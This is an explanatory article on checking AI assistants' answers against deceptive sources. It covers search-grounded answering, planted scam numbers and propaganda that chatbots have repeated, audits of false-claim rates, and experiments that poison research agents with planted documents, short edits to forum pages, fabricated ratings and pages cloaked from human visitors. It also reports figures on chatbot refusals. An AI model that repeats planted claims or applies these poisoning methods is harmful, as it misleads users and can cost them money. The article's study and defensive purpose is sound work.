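# Verifying and Corroborating AI Outputs When Information Sources May Be Deceptive

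## How does verifying an AI answer differ from trusting it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and summarizing what they find. Anyone can publish a web page, and some people publish pages to change those answers. Verifying an AI output means testing it without relying on the system's own statements. Trusting it means accepting it because the system has usually been right before. Verification borrows from journalism and the courts, where people have long asked whether two witnesses each saw an accident or one heard about it from the other.

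### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A large language model, the program at the core of an AI assistant, writes text using patterns it learned in training. Search gives it access to newer material, and the process is much the same across products. Google's documentation for its Gemini models uses the example of asking who won the 2024 European football championship. The model receives the question and outputs one or more search queries, here "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". A search engine runs them, and software adds the results to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes an answer in which each stretch of text has a link. In Google's sample, the sentence about Spain beating England 2-1 links to Al Jazeera, and the sentence about a record fourth title links to UEFA.

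None of these steps involves observing the match itself. The model works from text that somebody published and a search engine ranked. It may also skip the search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent documentation for Claude, Claude searches for current prices and recent events but answers questions about established facts directly. A direct answer gives the reader no page to check.

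Anthropic's documentation also contains a sample answer that gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date and place of birth, with a link to Wikipedia and a short quotation from the page. The software caps such quotations at 150 characters. This one includes the date but ends before the birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan, so someone who reads only the quotation has evidence only for the date.

A research agent repeats the same sequence many times and then produces a long cited report. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduce the sequence to three actions. At each step the model can search, which returns titles, addresses and snippets; fetch the full text of one page; or stop. It then writes the report from the pages it has fetched. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the steps in between as planning, searching,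 reading, analyzing and synthesizing. Searching and reading bring in outside text, while the model writes the text produced in the other three steps. Both kinds of text go into one running record, and every later step builds on it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds that commercial and open-source agents are converging on this loop.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a version from the time of the Claude Opus 4 model. A lead agent writes a plan and saves it to memory, then starts several sub-agents that search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then either orders more research or ends the research phase. After that, a separate citation agent goes through the finished report and the documents to find passages to attach to the report's sentences. A link in such a report therefore points to support for a sentence, which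 may not be the source the sentence came from.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that an agent's later queries depend on the pages it has already read, so a bad early page can change what the agent looks for next. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes several open-source agents that also keep interim findings and a list of trusted sources in a local store, which shapes the final report. An early mistake can stay in that store for the rest of the run.

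### A false phone number with real citations

Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a person who searched for "Swiggy customer care number", looking for the Indian delivery company, and called the number that came up. The man who answered posed as customer support and asked the caller to share their screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy's grocery service, Instamart, had no phone line, only chat. The OECD's incident record *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) lists Google's and OpenAI's systems as having displayed scammers' numbers to people who then lost money.

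According to Tom's Guide's *I almost got scammed by AI Overviews*, scammers post their own phone number beside a company's name on several obscure websites, forums and comment threads. The search system finds the number next to the name in several places and presents it as the company's contact.

Suppose the assistant writes "Instamart's customer-care number is such-and-such" and links the sentence to two of those pages. The sentence is a *claim*, a single statement that can be true or false. The citations are accurate, since anyone who clicks will find the number on the page. The claim therefore has *support*, meaning that a cited page states or implies it. It is still false, because its truth depends on whether the number reaches Instamart, not on what the pages say.

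*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of information came from and how it reached the reader. Here it runs from a scammer to a forum comment, then to a search index, a model and a user. The user normally sees only the end of this chain. If they could see all of it, they would know that one scammer wrote both pages. *Independent sources* are sources whose errors do not share a cause, such as a common origin, owner, tool or deceiver, so the two pages are not independent. *Corroboration* is support from further evidence that does not derive from the first source. The second page therefore adds no corroboration, and neither would more pages by the same scammer.

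*Verification* here could be as simple as opening the company's own app and looking for a contact page. The Instamart example is especially hard for the assistant because no true number exists, so there are no pages with the right number to find among the false ones. Researchers call this a *data void*, a topic on which little reliable material exists and poor sources dominate search results. The scammers' posts are *planted material*, content that someone published or altered so that AI systems would find it and repeat its claims.

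### What a good record is worth

Trusting a model means relying on its record, which is often sensible. For a question like the boiling point of water, nobody gains by lying, checking takes time, and an assistant that has been right on thousands of similar questions will probably be right again. This inference works because the new question resembles the old ones in every way that affects the answer.

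Deception breaks the resemblance. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which someone is trying to deceive the model, $a$ its accuracy on ordinary questions and $b$ its accuracy on the targeted ones. Its overall accuracy is then

$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,b.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 97% of ordinary questions correctly and that one question in 500 is targeted. If the model gets only 10% of the targeted questions right, its overall accuracy is 96.8%. If it gets 90% of them right, its overall accuracy is 97.0%. Most tests are too small to detect that difference in overall accuracy, but what matters to the person about to call the phone number is whether the model gets 10% or 90% of targeted questions right.

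Published scores are usually even less informative than this, because the test questions contain no deceiver. Luo and colleagues note that three established tests of research ability, GAIA, BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, include no adversary. Such tests estimate $a$ but not $b$. A deceiver also favors questions where a wrong answer brings in money or votes and where honest pages are scarce, rather than choosing at random. A better average record may even make planting false information more profitable, since more people will act on the answer without looking further.

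Researchers measure $b$ by planting false pages in a controlled setting and counting how often a model repeats them. The results are useful for comparing systems, but $b$ depends on the deceiver as well as the model. A score against last year's planted pages is again a past record, and the deceiver can read it too.

Asking the model how sure it is does not get around this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the most common one measure a model's internal state, not whether its answers are true. If the model learned an error in training, or is given the same false page each time, every sample will repeat the error.

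Verifying an AI answer means looking for evidence about that specific claim, but it still requires trust. A person who takes the number from the company's app is trusting the app, which a criminal could in principle have tampered with too. Checking the app still makes deception harder, because the deceiver would have to corrupt a second, unrelated channel as well as planting forum comments. How much safer this is depends on how unrelated the channels are.

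### Answers that carry their own test

People can check some outputs without consulting another source. A proof-checking program goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts or rejects it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Anyone can redo a calculation, or run code against any tests that come with it. The author's record and honesty matter little in these cases, though a person still has to read the formal statement to see whether it is the one they cared about, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Nobody can check a phone number this way, because the digits don't show whose number it is.

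A long-standing puzzle in cryptography shows how much a self-testing answer can establish. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects on which much of the internet's encryption and digital signing now relies. Each came with a "seed", an arbitrary 160-bit number. Hashing the seed (scrambling it by a fixed public procedure) gives one of the numbers that define the curve. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

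The best available explanation for the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had later forgotten the wording. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to a nonprofit (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*). In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke theory. Claude found the answer in under thirty minutes, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, and not from a joke.

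Nobody has to take Claude's word for this. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives the recipe, which he rewrote in the programming language Go in order to test it:

1. Start drand48 with the number 871696354, which is how Unix computers write 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Collect the output one byte at a time and cut it into blocks of 20 bytes.
3. Try each block as a seed under the published procedure and reject those that do not give a valid curve.
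4. The 1,842nd block is the seed of the curve P-256, exactly as NIST printed it in 2000.

Other clock times from 1997 and 1998 produce the seeds of the other curves. Valsorda took the method from Anthropic, so his program is not an independent discovery, but that hardly matters because the seeds had been in print for 26 years and nobody could have adjusted them to fit. The matches can't be luck either. Two years contain about $2^{26}$ seconds, and every published seed on Valsorda's list lies within the first $2^{13}$ blocks, so a search through all of those tries only about $2^{39}$ of the $2^{160}$ possible seeds.

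The result also rules out one possible method for the suspected backdoor. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described the method in 2017, and it would have needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, meaning $2^{70}$ options. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits, even if it had been able to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it.

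The recipe yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half. Perhaps a program had a bug. Rerunning the generator cannot show why, because the answer depends on what some people did in 1997. That requires other evidence, such as a surviving document or someone's recollection. But the joke story was also a recollection from people close to the events, and it sent searchers in the wrong direction for years, though there is no sign that anyone meant to mislead.

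### Honest errors and deceivers

Many false answers involve no deliberate deception. Yu and colleagues classified the failures in step-by-step logs of research agents. Some agents relied on search snippets without opening the page, and some failed to use evidence they had already retrieved. Others relied on the first source they found and ignored a later one that contradicted it, or filled a gap in the report with a statement that no page supported. Anthropic's testers noticed that its early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank high in search results, over academic papers that ranked lower.

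A reader can catch an unsupported statement by opening the cited page. This won't reveal a contradiction the AI ignored, because the cited page supports the claim and the AI's report omits the page that contradicts it. Finding that page requires a new search.

In an *adversarial information setting*, somebody can place, alter or withhold evidence to change an answer. How well a check works depends on what that person controls. Luo and colleagues rank the possibilities from C0, with no adversary, to C6. Malicious users (C4) and eavesdroppers (C5) concern harmful requests and privacy more than false answers. The table lists the other levels and what each means for someone checking a claim.

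| Level | What the deceiver can do | Consequence for a check |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; any error is honest | The cited page or a fresh search can expose the error |
| C1 | Publish pages | Several pages may agree because one person wrote them |
| C2 | Edit popular pages that belong to others, such as forum threads or wiki entries | The reputation of the site no longer vouches for the sentence |
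| C3 | Insert entries into search results, through advertisements or a compromised search tool | A second search through the same service may return the same entries |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search service, a page-fetching tool or a sub-agent | Everything that comes through the supplier is suspect, including pages fetched for the check |

The simplest level of deception takes little effort. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain says he wrote an article on his own website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up, and chatbots repeated it. At C2, the deceiver does not need a website. A change of about thirteen words to a forum page that agents often read can be enough to get a claim into their reports, and a filter that blocks unfamiliar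 domains will not catch it because the domain is familiar. There is almost no evidence to report about C6, since none of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed examines an attacker who controls a supplier.

A site owner at C1 can also serve one version of a page to an agent's software and another to human visitors, so a person who opens the citation sees a clean page. Search-engine spammers have used this trick for years, but none of the 34 studies examines it in research agents either. The trick makes it harder to tell honest error from deception. Luo and colleagues observe that when a citation will not open, a reader cannot tell whether the model invented it, the owner deleted the page, or the site showed the agent something it does not show to people.

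## How often does planted material change what AI systems say?

Researchers estimate this in two ways. In an audit, they ask public chatbots about false stories that are already circulating and count the bad answers. In a controlled experiment, they plant false material of their own and count how often an AI agent repeats it. Most audits since 2025 have found average failure rates between 5% and 40%. In the experiments, the false claim often appears in about half of the answers.

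### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a set of Kremlin-linked websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard attributed this to *LLM grooming*, the practice of publishing falsehoods in large numbers so that they enter language models' training data or the search indexes that chatbots use.

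Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and two-thirds of those came from Gemini. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, but only four answers used the link as evidence for the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, though about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

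The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and five more asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The other three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. The ten narrow questions were about data voids, and their answers contained all the Pravda links, 14 for NewsGuard's questions and 20 for the other five. An auditor who asks only about obscure claims will therefore find more Pravda links than one who asks about famous claims, even when testing the same chatbots.

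But this can't explain the whole gap. Each question got 32 answers, so NewsGuard's five questions got 160. Even if all 21 false answers were among those 160, the rate would be 13%, well short of 33%. Differences in scoring probably account for some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions or its coding rules, so outsiders cannot redo the count. The 5% is also uncertain. Three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict almost every time they got the same question, so the 416 answers contain little more information than 52 would (one from each chatbot for each of the 13 questions).

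Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does, since successful grooming should affect answers on all kinds of topics. This is fairly convincing for the links, but the evidence about the false answers is weaker, because 17 of the 21 did not use a Pravda link as support, and a falsehood that a model picked up in training would leave no link to count. The two explanations are also compatible, since someone can look for a void and fill it, much as scammers exploited Swiggy's lack of a phone line. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it applies to Pravda, whose sites translate pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

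### When a refusal counts as a failure

The trend in NewsGuard's regular audits depends on whether refusals count as failures. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35% over the same period. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* explains that refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots adopted live web search. The narrower figure is more useful for someone worried about planted material, because a person who gets a refusal at least has to look elsewhere.

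Refusals also complicate comparisons between countries. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes an August 2026 NewsGuard audit that used pro-China false claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so the figures don't show that they repeated the claims twice as often.

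The averages combine very different rates for individual chatbots. The Decoder's August 2025 figures range from 10% for Claude and about 17% for Gemini to 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's model. All the published figures are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each chatbot probably answered 30 questions, which would make the gap between Claude and Gemini only two answers.

NewsGuard's averages have been lower since then. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average of just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. The Western chatbots averaged 24% in August. NewsGuard changes the false claims between audits, so the decline may reflect easier questions as well as better chatbots.

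### Six chatbots and fifteen false stories

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* is a more detailed audit, which the US public broadcaster carried out with NewsGuard in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one (such as "did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true (such as "why did this happen?"). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

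NPR compared each answer with NewsGuard's fact-check of the story and asked three things:

- Did the answer begin with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenge the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyze the premise or the sources at any point?
- Did it reach the correct conclusion in the end?

Three yeses counted as a debunk, three noes as a complete failure, and any mixture as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot they tried rejected the premise.

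Some of the other answers contained a caution that a reader could easily miss. Meta AI attributed a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. The caution that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the answer's sixth paragraph.

NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sites may have caused some of the failures, or the harder stories may have had fewer good pages to cite.

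NPR used a looser definition of failure to compare chatbots with ordinary search. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, although as a group they still debunked the stories more than half the time. Google's AI Overview debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

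This ranking is rough. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so their scores come from different sets of questions. The search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have worsened the average for search. A page of results could also pass with a single reliable link, whether or not anyone would click on it.

A Google spokesperson objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. Google is right that the audit doesn't show how often ordinary users run into propaganda. But the people who plant stories choose the topics, so a test of how chatbots handle such stories has to ask about those topics.

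NPR asked all of its questions in English, and the answers may differ in other languages. The article mentions a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese media, and they found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom.

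### Before and after a fact-check

Timing also affects these results. NewsGuard noted in its report for June 2025 that reliable information about breaking news often arrived later than the false claims, so chatbots had little else to draw on. Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have tested what difference a correction makes by asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about a claim just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterward.

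In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model labelled a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, but gave the right answer once the fact-check was online. Two Gemini models continued to label an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

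Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos, which mainly test whether a model can recognize a fake or miscaptioned image. In one error, though, a Gemini model wrote that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and its links led to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers were consistently right, but by then Full Fact's own articles were available to Gemini.

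Chatbots did better on more settled subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics including voter ID and asylum support. None repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the most sensitive questions. They made more ordinary mistakes, such as giving outdated figures or presenting one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere.

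### When only one page exists

Thomas Germain's made-up article about hot-dog-eating journalists shows what happens in an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that search interest in the topic was a flat line, so his page had little competition. The article took 20 minutes to write. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated its claims within a day, but Claude did not. Germain also made up a ranking of hula-hooping traffic cops. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for it as they talked, the AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

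Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published another false article on the hot-dog topic, which put her in first place and cited a more recent contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking the claim helped it prevail over Notopoulos's. The debunking also seems to have corrected some answers. An anonymous reader's comment from 25 February, under Schneier's blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), quotes Grok describing Germain's article as deliberately fake.

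A void can also exist within a widely covered subject. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe a March 2026 television investigation that put fabricated reviews and rankings of a fictitious fitness tracker, Apollo-9, online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Many pages discuss fitness trackers, but none contained the information that this one did not exist.

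### One false document in a research task

Cases like Germain's show that planting can work, but not how often. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* reports an experiment measuring this for research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers made up a false conclusion, checked by hand that it was false, and generated documents supporting it. They made these documents available to the search tools of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different language models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

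None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model. Adding more documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. Their position in the search results hardly mattered either. Their style mattered more, with 61.0% adoption when they looked like scientific papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts.

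Timing had the largest effect. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents reached the agent before its research began, 44.2% when they arrived during the research, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a false document early still has time to find other pages that contradict it.

The language models could recognize these documents as misleading when asked. The researchers kept only documents that five models with search access had all classified as misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents. A model could therefore reject a document when checking it and later endorse its conclusion in a report. This doesn't prove that the models are good checkers in general, because the researchers revised or dropped any document that one of the five had judged real. A model that rejects false documents might also reject many true ones.

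Google's commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one planted document and 54% when given three. The rate with three dropped to 8% when the documents came from institutions with little apparent authority. The researchers could not alter Google's search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left web search on. Gemini may give more weight to a user's file than to a page it finds online, in which case the rate for planted web pages would be lower.

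*SafeSearch* (2025) covered a wider range of harms, with 300 test cases in five risk categories, and also found that search agents were highly vulnerable to unreliable results.

### Small edits to popular pages

A planted page has no effect if the agent never retrieves it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* measures both how often agents retrieve a page and how often planted text then affects their answers. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Whenever a search returned a chosen page that users can write on, such as a Reddit thread, software added about thirteen words promoting an invented product or business to the retrieved copy, leaving the live page unchanged.

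The agents relied on such pages a good deal. User-written pages made up 17% to 23% of everything they retrieved, and one agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison topic. The share of reports that named the invented item is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{named}) = P(\text{page retrieved}) \times P(\text{named} \mid \text{page retrieved}).$$

| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Item named, if page retrieved | Item named, all runs |
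|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The study's headline figure is that 38% to 51% of reports named the invented item, but this covers only runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the figure was 22% to 37%.

The results varied widely by topic. For questions about alternatives to the roadside-assistance company AAA, between 45% and 100% of reports named the invented service once the agent had retrieved the page. For cryptocurrency investments, the range was 0% to 30%, perhaps because the models gave less weight to a page about an unknown coin. For weight-loss supplements, the search never returned the altered page.

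After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of online supplement forums said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forums' pages. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements, most of which the US drug regulator had not approved, and used planted text to try to get one agent to recommend a nonexistent compound. The agent retrieved the text in 21.5% of runs and recommended the compound in 10%.

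The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. Instead, they counted how often those agents cited user-written pages. For the same 176 questions, such pages made up 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. The two products might therefore differ greatly in how often they would retrieve an altered page, although an agent can also read pages it does not cite.

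### Fabricated corroboration and later recovery

Bi and colleagues tested whether a false claim does more damage when it seems better supported. They gave ten models 120 shopping questions and a searchable collection of 72,039 real web pages, plus 770 false pages promoting invented brands. The brand and central claim stayed the same while the presentation varied across three levels. They ran every test twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with one that warned about unreliable evidence.

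The table shows the share of answers that recommended an invented brand, as a simple average over the ten models. It includes only runs in which the model had seen the brand on a false page. Even calling a brand "worth considering" counted as a recommendation.

| Level | How the false claim appears | Ordinary prompt | Warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As a bare assertion, typically in a personal or forum post | 43% | 29% |
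| 2 | Inside a guide, ranking or review | 48% | 36% |
| 3 | With apparent support from ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback | 51% | 39% |

The increase was modest and did not hold for every model. With the ordinary prompt, for example, Kimi-K3 did slightly worse at level 1 than at level 3. Results varied more between models than between levels. At level 3 with the same prompt, the rate ranged from 32% for Qwen3.8-27B to 69% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

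The researchers also measured how often models checked the claim before answering. They counted a check only if the model searched for independent evidence about the invented brand and then opened a new page that was not one of the planted ones. About 2% of runs included such a check with the ordinary prompt, and about 17% did with the warning. With the warning, models checked equally often at all three levels but recommended the invented brand more often at the higher levels, so less checking does not explain the extra failures at level 3. Models seem to have been less likely to revise their conclusions when the false claim appeared to be corroborated.

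A model may also accept a false claim at first and drop it later, which the researchers call recovery. With the warning prompt, models that checked a claim after accepting it recovered in 9 of 11 cases at level 1, 6 of 9 at level 2 and 2 of 3 at level 3. These 23 cases, out of 3,600 runs, are too few to show a trend. The number is small partly because few models made such a check and partly because some wrote nothing before their final answer to show what they had accepted.

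Other changes had clearer effects. The researchers tested two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, with and without step-by-step reasoning before answering. Reasoning lowered the rate of false recommendations by 9 to 20 percentage points. Both models also did better when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer from a single batch of pages.

### Why experiments give higher figures than audits

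Much of the gap comes from whether the system reads the false page. NPR's figures include answers from chatbots that may never have retrieved any propaganda. Bi and colleagues leave out runs where the model did not see the invented brand, and in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* the material the agent could search included planted documents on the exact topic of its task. The experiments therefore mostly measure the effect of false material once a system has seen it, while audits also reflect how often systems see it.

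Audits also tend to use claims that someone has already corrected. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story in NPR's test, and NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others suggesting that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. The experimenters invented their claims, so no page existed that specifically refuted them. The wording of the question probably matters too. "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" states the claim that needs checking, whereas a request for a good fitness tracker doesn't indicate that one of the brands might not exist.

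Neither method shows how often people get false answers in everyday use. That also depends on how many of their questions someone has targeted, which outsiders have little data on. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish aggregated usage data. The rate of false answers could vary enormously by subject. If a planted page turns up for one question in a thousand and half of the resulting answers repeat it, one answer in 2,000 is false for this reason. In the supplement experiment, where the text turned up in about one run in five, the figure was one in ten.

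## How much do several agreeing sources prove?

Finding a claim on several websites is stronger evidence for it when those pages would have been less likely to appear if the claim were false. Three reporters who each phoned a different witness would rarely all make the same mistake, but one false press release can easily lead to three articles that repeat it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies the difference.

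### What each report adds

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Let $H$ mean that the claim is true and $E$ be the evidence. Bayes' rule gives $P(H\mid E)=P(E\mid H)P(H)/P(E)$, and the same expression holds for "not $H$". Dividing one by the other removes $P(E)$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

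The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two reports are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Honest reports of a real event tend to agree because the event happened, and that alone doesn't make them dependent.

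Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, and each report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first report brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second independent report brings them to 4 to 1, and a third to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Now suppose the second and third pages automatically reprint the first. Once the first page exists, the reprints will appear whether the claim is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. If a deceiver can make the first report just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, every ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

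| Agreeing reports | Independent | Copies of one report | Equally likely if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 20% |

The invented ratings and certificates in Bi and colleagues' shopping tests belong in the last column, because anyone willing to invent them could do so for any product.

Even a modest chance that someone is deceiving the reader limits what agreement can prove. Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that someone has planted every report the reader finds. The probability of seeing these agreeing reports is then at least 10% if the claim is false and at most 100% if it is true, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10. If the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 4 (20%), they can't rise above 10 to 4 (about 71%), however many reports agree. To get past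 that limit, the reader needs evidence that this deceiver could not have planted.

A reprint can still add some evidence if the editor checks stories before running them. Such an editor might reprint 90% of the true stories and 60% of the false ones. The reprint would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 60%. Much of the reporting that people and AI systems read falls between full independence and pure copying.

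### Sources that are partly independent

The *effective number of sources* is how many fully independent sources a set of partly dependent ones is worth. The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published the usual formula in 1985. For $k$ sources whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each source gives a numerical estimate with error variance $v$, the average of $k$ independent estimates has variance $v/k$. If the errors have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance is $v[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$, the same as for $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates.

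With ten sources and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. With a hundred sources it is 1.98, and adding more can never raise it above 2, the formula's upper limit of $1/\rho$. Averaging can remove errors specific to each source, but not the error they share.

The effective number can be used as a rough exponent in Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 would multiply the odds by $4^{1.8}$, or about 12, and raise the probability from 20% to 76%. At the ceiling, the probability would be 80%, the same as for two independent reports.

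The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, that all the sources are equally accurate, and that every pair has the same correlation. Real sources rarely meet these assumptions. A typical set of search results might contain five copies of one article and two separate investigations, in which case grouping the copies first is better than choosing one average correlation. The formula also assumes unbiased errors, so it gives no protection against a deceiver who pushes every estimate in the same direction.

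For yes-or-no claims, the discount is a little different. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates it exactly for an artificial case in which each report is right 65% of the time and three reports from one source all agree. In the table, "dependence" is the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is. The last column assumes the claim had a 50% chance of being true before the reports.

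| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total worth, in independent reports | Worth by the formula | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 69% |
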